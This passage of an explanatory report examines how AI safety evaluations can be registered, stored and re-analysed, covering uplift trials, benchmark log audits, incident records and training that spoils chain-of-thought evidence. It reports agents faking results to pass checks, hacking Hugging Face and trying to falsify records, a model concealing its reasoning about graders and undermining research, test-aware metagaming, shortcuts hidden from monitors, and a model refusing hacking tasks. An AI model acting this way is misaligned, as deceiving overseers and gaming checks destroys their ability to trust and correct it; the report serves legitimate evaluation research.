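The last row, counted from the entries in the published results, is needed to interpret the headline figures. With the food diaries, 27% of false effects carried over to the next model, but 24% of all results were false effects. Knowing that a set-up had produced a false effect on one model was therefore almost no help in predicting whether it would do so on the next, which is what a good registration should achieve. With the peer reviews, 26% of false effects carried over, compared with a rate of 12% across all results, so some set-ups did keep part of their influence.

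A one-in-four chance of a false effect is still far too high for a finished study, but this is mostly because the 53% bar was so low. A fair coin tossed 100 times has about a 31% chance of landing heads at least 53 times. Thomas and colleagues chose a low bar to detect small manipulations. A conventional significance test on 100 pairs would require 59%, which only two of the 184 food-diary results reached.

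The team then followed its own advice and registered the study on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Seven set-ups had produced false effects on GPT 5.4, the last model released before the registration, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. This result agrees with the earlier ones, but with only seven cases, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 49% to 97%.

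Thomas and colleagues used GPT 5.4, which was not on their registered list of earlier models because it had appeared only shortly before. They disclose this, and readers can check whether the change helped them. The latest model on the list, GPT 5.3 Chat, had produced five false effects. All five failed on Grok 4.20, so the study would have looked slightly better if the team had kept to its list.

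A researcher seeking a false result could register the set-up that had produced the largest false effect so far, or the one that had produced a false effect on the most models. At least 60% of these choices still failed to produce one on the next model. Real effects carried over more often. When the team resampled the food diaries so that the second day really was lower more often, a test on the next model detected the difference about as often as a repeat test on the same model did.

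Registering many set-ups privately is a more serious way around the method. If each has an independent 27% chance of carrying over, someone who registers five has a 79% chance that at least one will carry over. Thomas and colleagues reply that this is a problem for registration in general and that registries have some defences. AsPredicted blocks nearly identical submissions, and the Open Science Framework eventually makes every registration public.

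Waiting for a newer model without registering anything offers much less protection. Four of the six models released after the team's registration still produced a false effect with at least one of the 11 set-ups, and a researcher free to search through the set-ups could have found it. Registering first adds little delay. Someone who registered on a random day during the period studied would have waited a median of about ten days for the next eligible model.

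A developer deciding whether to release a particular model cannot use this method directly. The developer of the invented model Heron needs to know what Heron does, and good behaviour by the next model would not show that Heron is safe. The method suits claims about language models in general, or studies that use the model only as a measuring instrument. For example, a developer could register its scoring rules, then use the next eligible model to be released to judge Heron's answers.

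The nearest equivalent for Heron itself is to register the evaluation while the model is still in training. The team would use the previous model to settle the prompts and scoring, deposit the plan, and run the tests once Heron was finished. In the earlier example, the team deposited its plan after training ended, so outsiders had to take its word that nobody had already tried the tests. An earlier deposit would be more convincing, but developers test partly trained versions, and they can retrain a model after a bad result and call the new version final. The plan would have to say which version counts and require the team to report results from every version it tested.

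Outside evaluators can register a plan more credibly than the developer can. If they have no early access to the model, a plan they register before its release is as convincing as one for a medical trial.

### A registered trial of biological uplift

Registration can be credible for uplift studies, as it is for medical trials, because a company cannot secretly repeat an eight-week laboratory trial until it likes the result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes such a trial, which the research group Active Site ran from June to August 2025. It was the largest public trial of its kind.

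The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They used harmless materials to work on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could search the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safety filters switched off. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

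The team registered the trial before it began, but registered the detailed statistical plan only after the trial was under way. By then, so few participants were succeeding that the original main statistical test would have been unreliable, and the plan replaced it with one designed for small numbers. After the trial ended, the team lowered the standard for success in producing a virus to a fifth of the original level, because participants had received too little material to meet the original standard.

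These decisions came late, but the people making them did not know which group was doing better. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both groups before anyone assessed them. The investigators and statisticians stayed blind until the plan and the analysis code were ready. They could see that few people were succeeding, but could not tell which choice would favour the models. The plan therefore counts as prespecified for the comparison between the groups.

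Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). After seeing this, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled the results of all five tasks to get a more precise estimate.

| Measure | When chosen | Success with models relative to without | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | Before the trial | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
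| Core tasks, estimated from pooled data | After the results | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task of this kind, estimated from pooled data | After the results | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The trial was too small to show that models of this generation were safe, though a developer could report the first row as "no significant uplift" and draw that conclusion. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to finish, but far fewer did, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of finding a significant effect.

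If the models had doubled the odds, the study would still have reported "not significant" 64% of the time, compared with at least 95% if they made no difference. A "not significant" result therefore favours "no effect" over "doubled odds" by only about 1.5 to 1. The actual counts favour "no effect" by roughly 2.5 to 1, because the group with models did slightly worse. Both ratios are too small to reassure someone who was already worried.

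To support a claim of no dangerous uplift, a developer has to say how much uplift would be dangerous and then show that the true figure is probably lower. The registered result's interval ends at 2.62, so it would narrowly pass if the limit were a threefold increase in success and fail if the limit were a doubling. The registered test covered only whether the models helped, so a developer who chose the threefold limit today would already know that the trial passes it.

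Hong and colleagues label the pooled estimate as post hoc. They turned to it after the main result proved uninformative, so it is weaker evidence of a benefit than a planned analysis with the same numbers would be. The other statistical models they tried gave broadly similar overall estimates. In the pooled analysis, the probability that the models helped at least a little on a typical task is 85.5%. A rough calculation from the interval gives about a one in eight chance that they more than doubled success. These figures are a good reason not to treat the registered result as reassurance, although they do not prove danger.

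Another unplanned analysis suggests the same thing. The team divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of those steps, the share of participants who completed the step was larger in the group with models. Many participants in this group got further without finishing, which the main outcome did not measure. In a longer trial, some of them might have finished, or they might have got stuck at the same point as everyone else.

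Even a perfectly registered result would apply only to the models and people in the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. The models are now more than a year old.

### Judging departures from a plan

The laboratory team changed its plan before it knew how the groups compared. Other teams depart from their plans later, or run out of time to carry them out, and readers must then judge how much this matters. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) lets readers do this by listing each registered test beside the one actually run.

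The study tested whether language models withhold medical information that people need. It used 60 invented cases, 44 of which formed pairs in which a patient presented a problem once and a doctor presented the same problem once. In one pair, a patient whose psychiatrist has retired has ten days left of a sedative that can be dangerous to stop suddenly. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the doctor a schedule for reducing the dose but refused to give one to the patient.

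Six models answered every case ten times, producing 3,600 answers. Each answer received a score from 0 to 4 for harmful omissions. The main scorer was Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models, which followed a checklist written by a physician. Gemini 3 Flash scored the answers separately with a simpler rubric.

| Registered plan | What happened | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Main scorer rates all 3,600 answers, and pilot data play no part | It rated 245 of them, and the analysis added 540 answers from a pilot | Most of the main scores come from data the plan excluded |
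| Leave out empty answers | The analysis gave them the worst score | All six models show significant omissions, instead of five |
| Test the gap between patient and doctor for each model | The analysis did this and added a test of the average | Three of five models are significant, and so is the average |
| Check the main scorer against physicians | Physicians checked the second scorer instead | The main scorer is almost unchecked |

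The change to empty answers does little harm because Gringras also reports the result as planned, which readers can use instead. With those answers left out, GPT-5.2 no longer shows a significant level of omissions (*p* = 0.08).

Using the pilot data is more serious. Plans usually exclude such data because the researcher may have formed the hypotheses by looking at them. The general finding does not depend on the pilot, however, because the second scorer, which rated the answers from the main run, also found that models told patients less than they told doctors. The average difference across five models was 0.22 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.36), compared with 0.38 points from the main scorer.

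The finding about Claude Opus is much less certain. When Opus scored its own answers, it had the largest gap of any model, at 0.65 points. The second scorer measured Opus's gap at only 0.06 and found by far the largest gap, 0.83, in Llama 4. As a safeguard against such disagreement, the plan required changes to the main scorer's instructions if its agreement with physicians was too low, but that check never took place. The physicians and the main scorer both scored only seven of the same answers. The main scorer gave these an average of 1.43, while the two physicians gave them averages of 0.14 and 0.00.

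The comparisons cover only seven answers, and the physicians used the simpler rubric, which is more lenient towards answers that refer the patient elsewhere. But these are the only direct comparisons available, and they suggest the main scorer may be too harsh. A reader could reasonably accept that the models as a group told patients less, but reserve judgement on Opus.

Nobody could have reached that conclusion without the registration, because the results alone don't show that the pilot data were supposed to be left out or that a planned check was missing. The plan also made it harder to leave out a failed hypothesis. Gringras predicted that models with more safety training would show larger gaps, and reported that the data did not support this.

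### Practical objections

Developers may reasonably worry about publishing their plans, because a public plan may contain the test questions and a model trained later could learn the answers. Carro and colleagues allow evaluators to keep a registration private or share it only with a trusted third party or review board. A developer could publish its thresholds and decision rules, which would give a model little advantage on the test, and leave the questions with an outside body.

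The outside body matters because test questions can also leak inside the company. If the people who write the tests work beside the people who train the model, the model could be trained on the questions even if they are kept from the public. A third party that holds the questions until the model is finished guards against both public and internal leaks. It can also confirm how many plans the developer deposited.

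Registering an evaluation for the next model has a version of this problem, since the public plan identifies the prompts and data before the model appears. A wait of about ten days leaves little time to train on them, but a year would leave plenty.

Time is a more difficult constraint. Apollo Research had three days to examine Astra, and Carro and colleagues accept that their protocol does not suit very short deadlines. They also point out that when evaluators write a plan, they are doing work early that they would have to do later anyway, such as deciding how to analyse the data. They cite AISI, which reported in 2024 that it uses preregistration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining quality.

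A plan can be short. The template from Thomas and colleagues has eight fields, including the hypothesis, the scoring formula and how to handle unusable answers. Evaluators who test every new model could register a standing plan once and add only the model's name and any changes each time. Developers would eventually learn what the plan contains, so evaluators would need to keep replacing the questions.

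Registration does not forbid exploration, so testers can still look for dangers nobody thought of when the plan was written. They would miss those dangers if they only followed the plan. Carro and colleagues and Vaccaro both ask only that evaluators label exploratory work as such. The laboratory trial's analysis of small steps is a useful example, because the registered outcome alone would have hidden most of what the participants achieved.

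Labeling an unexpected failure "exploratory" does little to weaken it as evidence, because a failure that others can reproduce counts in full no matter when it is found. If an open-ended search finds nothing, readers need to know how hard the testers looked. A team can register the number of testers, their hours and tools, and what would count as a serious finding, without deciding in advance what the testers will try.

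Suppose the testers notice, while reading transcripts for another purpose, that Heron sometimes hides its mistakes. They should report this at once and label it exploratory. If the developer then retrains Heron and wants to claim the behaviour is gone, it can register a new set of scenarios before the retrained model is ready. An outside body should write those scenarios, because the developer already knows which earlier scenarios Heron failed.

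## What can stored models, transcripts and logs show later?

Somebody must keep the transcripts for testers to find hidden mistakes in them later. A transcript shows what a model did once, under one set of conditions, but researchers who have the saved model can change the conditions and run it again.

### Testing an old model again

METR estimates an AI model's "time horizon", the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person, which METR either measures or estimates. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR published new estimates for older models after enlarging its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubling the number that would take a person eight hours or longer.

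| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The new estimate for the November version of GPT-4 was just below its old uncertainty range, and the estimates for the other four models stayed inside theirs. But estimates for the oldest models fell and those for the newer ones rose, so progress since 2023 looked faster, with time horizons doubling every 131 days instead of every 165. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the two sets may not measure quite the same thing.

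METR retested only 14 of its 33 models. Companies had withdrawn some of the rest from public use. Others, such as GPT-2, needed very different testing software or had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend.

Even a model that is still being sold may have changed. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that some providers replace a model without changing its name, and that resellers may offer compressed versions. If the developer published a hash of the model file at release, later testers could check that they had the same model.

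Results also depend on the testing software. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes with METR's old software to 164 minutes with its new software, while GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0.

If a saved model passes a new test of a dangerous ability, it already had that ability at release, although people may not have had the tools to bring it out then. Retesting is also useful when existing tests are too easy for a new model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. A company that keeps today's models can measure them reliably once someone builds harder tasks.

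Researchers can sometimes correct an estimate from stored results without running the model again. METR estimates each model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. In March 2026, it fixed a mistake in the fitting method that had made the curves too shallow, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) then applied other reasonable methods to the same results. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but only about 7 hours if METR left out the publicly available tasks. The estimate would also have dropped, to 9 hours, if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, because its occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and raised the task length at which it predicted 50% success. Anyone who reanalyses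 stored results could choose a method that gives a convenient answer, so it helps that METR published the alternatives together.

### Before and after safety training

A model that refuses to answer a dangerous question gets the same score as one that doesn't know the answer. If a developer keeps only the finished model, later testers may be unable to tell the difference. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, therefore want companies to test a version without safeguards as well as the version they release. Each combination of results calls for a different response:

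| | Released version refuses dangerous requests | Released version often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability without safeguards** | Probably safe, even if anyone can download the model | May be safe, but stronger models will need better safeguards |
| **Dangerous ability without safeguards** | May be safe if users can reach it only through the company's service | Unsafe to release until the safeguards improve |

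Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry, which models almost never refuse, and 39 openly dangerous questions on the same subject. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o had similar knowledge, scoring 70% to 75% on the multiple-choice questions. A test of knowledge alone would not have shown that GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with 10% to 15%.

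The verdict also depends on the score limit. Both models need strong safeguards if a score of 60% is too high, but neither counts as dangerous if 80% is acceptable. Bowen and colleagues applied both limits to scores they already had, and they say the results are not definitive safety assessments.

If developers teach a model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests at the same time, they cannot save a version from before safety training and have to build a "helpful-only" version for testing. Researchers with access to the model's weights can sometimes do this later. Bowen and colleagues retrained Llama 3 models to refuse much less, and the models kept roughly the same accuracy on the chemistry questions. But a retrained model is a new model, and a poor score might mean that the retraining damaged it.

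The risk of theft is a good reason not to keep an unrestricted model. The developer has to weigh that risk against losing the chance to find out later what the model could do.

### What rereading transcripts has found

Refusals can spoil a test without anyone noticing. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* re-examines 6,390 transcripts from the institute's private hacking tests, in which nine models each attempted 71 tasks ten times. One model, labelled B4, did not engage with the task in about 30% of its attempts. In those transcripts, 95% of its messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that." It often typed this into the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

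The original scores counted each of these refusals as a failure. The transcripts showed that AISI did not know whether B4 was able to do the tasks. They could not settle the question, so AISI would have to rerun the model with different prompts or test a version that did not refuse. Three other models often gave up partway through and asked the user for help or said the task was impossible. AISI used another language model to label this behaviour, but had not yet validated the labels.

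Rereading logs can also show that a success was not genuine. Kapoor and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and used a language model to search some of the logs. Some agents had found the answers online instead of solving the task, and others had written in plausible results to pass the automatic checks. One agent had used the wrong credit card to book a flight. The team also found that one agent program contained real test questions as examples, and discarded its results after paying for the runs. The researchers read a sample of the logs that the language model had flagged, which let them estimate how often it raised a false alarm but not how much it missed.

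*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) re-examined logs from 13 models on one of these benchmarks, in which agents serve an airline's customers. It found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Some had official answers that broke the airline's policy, and others had ambiguous instructions, bad data or faulty scoring. Without those tasks, the average rate at which agents solved a task five times in a row rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

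These averages imply that the agents had succeeded on only about 2% of the discarded tasks. Removing 25 tasks that almost no agent passes will double the average whether the tasks are broken or just very hard, and the researchers had started by looking for tasks with very low success rates. The correction therefore depends on whether each task was faulty. Kirgis and colleagues checked them all by hand, and another team had independently found many of the same problems, so the new figure is probably closer to the truth.

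The logs also showed how easily customers could talk an agent into breaking company policy, which the benchmark did not score separately. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often.

Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found a grading error in the airline tasks on Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard, where a general-purpose agent program trailed a specialised one by 13 percentage points. The general-purpose program often ended conversations in a way that did not trigger the grader, so the system graded only 51% of its runs and stored the rest as failures. Liu graded the ungraded runs without rerunning any agent, and the gap closed. Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent could pass by leaving the airline's database unchanged. On tasks that required a change, the program's success rate rose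 only from 28% to 33%.

Liu also found that 68% of 2,334 stored records included the grader's actions among the agent's. In 58 of these, the agent had done nothing, but the record showed the complete correct sequence of actions. A researcher who searched those records for misconduct or skill could easily have attributed the grader's work to the agent.

Regrading can introduce new errors. When Liu rescored four files from a related benchmark with that benchmark's updated software, their scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The software had misidentified the type of test and left out some of the tools, but it still produced a score. Liu's first audit also missed 73 of the airline runs that the grader had scored, and Liu later published a correction.

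### Searching 50,000 transcripts for deception

Suppose a developer has stored 50,000 transcripts of agents doing office work and now wants to know how often the agents deceived their users. Nobody collected the transcripts for this purpose, so the developer can apply the four conditions that medical researchers use for stored tumour samples.

An archive that is missing only a small share of transcripts can still be missing a large share of the deception. Suppose a developer ran its agents 51,000 times and kept 50,000 transcripts, 50 of which (0.1%) contain deception. The 1,000 missing runs may be ones that crashed, perhaps because an agent had tampered with something. If 5% of them contained deception, that is another 50 cases, so the archive is missing half of the total.

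*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers from AISI, METR and other organisations, removes incomplete runs in its worked example. This makes sense because the example checks whether a hacking test worked properly, but a search for deception should include those runs.

The transcripts also need enough detail to distinguish a lie from a mistake. An agent that falsely reports finishing a job may have misread an error message. The developer needs to see what the agent saw and, if possible, its chain of thought.

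Few developers could read 50,000 long transcripts, so a language model will have to score them, and its errors can distort the measured rate of deception. Suppose 50 of the transcripts are deceptive, and the model catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones. It will flag 45 deceptive transcripts and about 50 honest ones, giving a measured rate of 0.19%, almost twice the true rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem in measuring how often online content breaks a platform's rules.

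*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a standard correction:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of deceptive transcripts that the scorer flags, here 0.9, and specificity is the share of honest ones that it does not flag, here 0.999. With these values, the formula gives the correct answer of 0.1%. But if the scorer flags 0.15% of honest transcripts instead of 0.1%, the same measurement implies a true rate of only about 0.04%. To tell those two error rates apart, people would have to check many thousands of honest transcripts.

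Reading the 95 flagged transcripts and discarding the false alarms is much easier than finding the cases that the scorer missed. Kirgis and colleagues advise researchers looking for rare behaviour to worry mainly about missed cases, which in this example are among the 49,905 unflagged transcripts. If people read 1,000 of those at random and find no deception, there could still be up to about 150 missed cases under the 3/*n* rule.

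Some scorers miss most of what they are supposed to find. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes one that caught about a fifth of the problem patterns in conversations with agents that handle transactions. If the developer doesn't know how much its scorer misses, it can't use a finding of no deception to set an upper limit on the true rate. The developer can test the scorer on planted examples, such as transcripts from a model instructed to lie, but staged lies may be easier to catch than real ones.

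A scorer's accuracy on the transcripts that people checked may not carry over to the rest. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out that checking more transcripts of the same kind does not remove this problem. A small check can also leave the result very uncertain. With 48 checked answers in each of two groups, the paper's correction reduced an apparent difference of 11 percentage points to 3, with a range from −15 to +20.

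The scorer built by Dubois and colleagues matched a person's labels on 99% of 400 samples, but it was used to detect refusals, which are easier to recognise than deception. After reading the results, the team revised one definition and compared the new version with the same labels. Kirgis and colleagues recommend a final check on transcripts that were not used to develop the scorer.

Nobody can write a good definition of deception for these 50,000 transcripts without reading some of them. The developer can set aside 1,000 for this purpose and also use them to improve the scorer. Before scoring the other 49,000, it should write down the definition, the version of the scorer, how to treat unclear cases, and what rate of deception would contradict its safety claim. An outside body could hold the 49,000 transcripts until this plan is written, or the storage system could record every search, so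 that others can check that the plan came first.

The developer could split the archive in two to get a second set of transcripts, but both halves would come from the same tasks and have the same gaps. Transcripts from different tasks, or from real customers who agreed to this use, would provide a better check, as long as they come from the same version of the model. Customer transcripts are especially valuable if the agents may have behaved differently in the original tasks because they recognised they were being tested.

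To learn whether a monitor reduces deception, the developer also needs to have switched it on for randomly selected runs. Otherwise, staff may have monitored mainly the runs they expected to go wrong.

A low rate is only as believable as these checks, but 45 confirmed cases of deception count in full, however late the question.

### What incident records leave out

A good archive includes uneventful runs, which incident records usually leave out. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. These incidents show that such behaviour happens, but nobody can calculate its rate without knowing how many runs they came from.

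A rate can mislead even when the total number of runs is known. In July 2026, AISI reviewed all 122 runs of a hacking evaluation after an alert. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026) reports that agents had taken unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, or 8%. According to the Japanese news digest TechFeed, Anthropic reported the same month that it had reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had reached real organisations' systems. That is about one run in 23,500.

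The two rates are not comparable. AISI's test was permissive and involved real external systems. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left a route to the internet open. Anthropic's rate should be based only on the runs in which a model could have used that route, which are probably far fewer than 141,006.

Companies also miss incidents or discover them late. OpenAI traced the main part of its agents' attack on Hugging Face to 8 July 2026, but its monitoring did not raise an alert until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, it had missed early signals, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026),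 Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked from records after the event. According to Greenblatt's summary, they found that agents had tried to falsify some of those records. METR has since argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure.

New versions make the record even harder to interpret. Suppose a developer records 12 incidents in a million sessions, releases an update, and then records six in 400,000 sessions. The number of incidents has halved, but the rate has risen from 12 to 15 per million. With so few incidents, that rise could easily be chance, or the developer may have improved its monitoring and caught incidents it would previously have missed.

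Outsiders usually have even less evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* explains that existing reporting systems rely mostly on public information, which leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought.

After the Hugging Face incident, METR proposed that companies log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. Investigators would find out which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or worked with each other. They would also look for the cause in the models' training and ask whether the company's planned fixes would address it.

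METR wants investigators to be able to interview staff, read complete transcripts, search the training data and run the models in similar situations. In the most thorough investigations, they might retrain a model without some of its data. These experiments are important because investigators who already know what happened can easily find an explanation that fits. If a model trained without the tasks they blame misbehaves just as often, their explanation is probably wrong. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

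### What developers need to keep

Investigators cannot rerun a deleted model, and they cannot remove training data that the developer can no longer identify. Developers therefore have to decide what to keep before they know which questions people will ask.

| What to keep | What it lets people do later |
|---|---|
| The exact model, with a version from before safety training or a helpful-only version | Retest its abilities and see what the safeguards changed |
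| Training data and a history of the training runs | Look for the cause of a behaviour |
| Prompts, settings, testing software and each version of the grader | Separate a change in the model from a change in the test |
| Every run, including those that crashed | Calculate rates from the right total |
| Full transcripts that identify who produced each entry | Separate the agent's actions from those of users and graders |
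| Amount of use, and the dates when each model and safeguard was active | Compare incident rates between versions |
| A log of every search of the archive | Check that a plan came before the results |

Liu suggests two changes that would take little work. The first is for leaderboards to report the share of runs that received a grade. If readers had seen "51% graded" beside the general-purpose program's score, they would have known to be careful. The second is to store corrections inside the archive, because people who have already downloaded the files may never see a notice on a website. Kapoor's team confirmed the errors and added notes to its leaderboard within five weeks, but the archived files remain unchanged.

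Other records contain private conversations or trade secrets. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators controlled access. Developers also need to store copies where the agents cannot alter them.

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of keeping "comprehensive, centralized records" of all its critical AI development work. It plans to use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems. The company describes this as a public goal, not a firm commitment, and will grade its own progress. Many of these records would also help outside researchers check an old safety claim, if Anthropic keeps them long enough and gives those researchers access.

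## Can alignment be judged from tests chosen after training?

Training records matter most when a developer makes claims about a model's tendencies, because training can change what a later test measures. Late testing is less of a problem for claims about abilities. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was later found to be very good at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, but Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that nobody knew this at release because the test for it did not exist yet. The finding is still valid, since succeeding at a task proves that a model has the ability regardless of when the test was designed.

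A model may behave well in a test because training has fitted it to tests of that kind, or because it has noticed that someone is checking. Suppose a model deceives its users in 5% of real jobs. If it acted the same way in tests, about 60 clean runs would rule out a rate that high, by the 3/*n* rule. If it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those, its rate in tests falls to 0.5%, and testers need about 600 clean runs. If it recognises every test, no number of clean runs is enough. Testers rarely know how often a model recognises their tests.

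Bad behaviour in a test does not establish whether a model is aligned either. It proves that the model can act that way, but the model may have taken the risk only because it judged the scenario to be fake.

### How training spoils a test

Training on a test is the simplest way to spoil it. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes less obvious ways. Training a model on honeypots, which are scenarios built to tempt it into misconduct, may improve its test scores by teaching it to recognise honeypots. Penalising whatever cheating the developer notices may also improve the scores, by shifting the model towards cheating that the developer does not notice.

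A model's chain of thought is especially easy to spoil as evidence. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring a model's written reasoning for misbehaviour can work far better than monitoring only its actions and answers. That advantage depends on the model having no reason to hide misbehaviour in its reasoning. If training rewards reasoning that looks innocent, the model may learn to leave out signs of misbehaviour.

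Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google found an example in one of its own training runs. A penalty for shortcuts, meaning tricks that earn a good score without doing the task properly, had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

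A monitor that searched the reasoning for telltale words would have recorded a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If we take the 26% as the rise in the number of shortcuts, every 1,000 at the start became 1,260 at the end, and the number that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 112 to about 460. This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, and one run is weak evidence of how large the effect usually is. But in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, it kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, so the penalty was probably the cause.

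Someone who read the final transcripts a year later would find that the model seldom discusses shortcuts, but a model that seldom considers them could produce much the same text. Rescoring the transcripts with a better judge would not distinguish the two cases, because they differ in what information was available to the training software when it assigned rewards. Nobody can work that out from the transcripts if the developer did not record it.

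Other developers have made the same mistake. Anthropic disclosed that its training software had access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it decided not to release generally. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error in Opus 4.6's training affected fewer than 0.01% of samples but was concentrated near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because staff were unclear about whether they meant to avoid exposing it.

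Redwood Research contrasted this record with OpenAI's, praising OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI later discovered that in some training runs for recent models, the language models grading the work could read the reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* recounts this and mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that the exposure did no damage. Still, specialists who had read much of the model reasoning OpenAI had published had the wrong impression of how the company produced it.

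These errors are easy to catch when they occur. Redwood suggests reading 100 random examples of the exact input the training software receives. If 8% of all examples contain the reasoning, the chance that none of those 100 does is about one in 4,000. This check would almost certainly miss an error that affects 0.01% of samples, so Redwood also proposes an automatic test that changes the written reasoning, leaves the rest of the episode alone, and checks whether the reward changes. Redwood thinks Anthropic could have built a reliable process in a couple of person-weeks. It also accepts that Anthropic's risk reports did not rely heavily on the chain of thought, so the errors damaged the company's claims less than they might have.

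Developers can make up some of the loss afterwards by measuring how informative a model's reasoning is now. OpenAI has done this for o3 and three versions of GPT-5, and added the results to system cards it had already published. This retrofitted evidence is useful because the tests concern the finished model and anyone with access can repeat many of them. However, the tests cannot establish that the model reasons as openly outside the test tasks.

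There are signs that some models do not. Anthropic's researchers examined Mythos Preview's internal activity during training and found that it sometimes considered how a grader would score its work without writing this down. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that at least one case involved deliberate concealment. Anthropic could not tell how much the exposed 8% had contributed. In another test, researchers gave the model a task in which it had already begun to undermine some research. According to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, a late version continued to undermine the research in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6, and when it did, its actions were much more likely to contradict its reasoning.

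### What models do when they suspect a test

Test awareness can grow even when nobody trains a model on safety tests. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked it through part of o3's training, before any alignment training. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, while the share on capability tests stayed at zero. The researchers also measured a broader habit they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone might grade or monitor it, whether or not the task mentions this. Metagaming rose on both kinds of test.

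Alignment training did not reliably remove the habit:

| Test of o3 | Metagaming, before and after | Misbehaviour, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Admit that a coding task is impossible | 62.1% to 58.3% | Not stated |
| Answer questions honestly when a high score would block release | 23.5% to 54.5% | 1.7% to 10.8% |
| Record readings truthfully when they break a limit | 54.9% to 2.7% | 95.2% to 0.7% |

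Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell whether the model learned to be honest for good reasons or learned to stop writing about the grader, so the last row may not be the great success it looks like.

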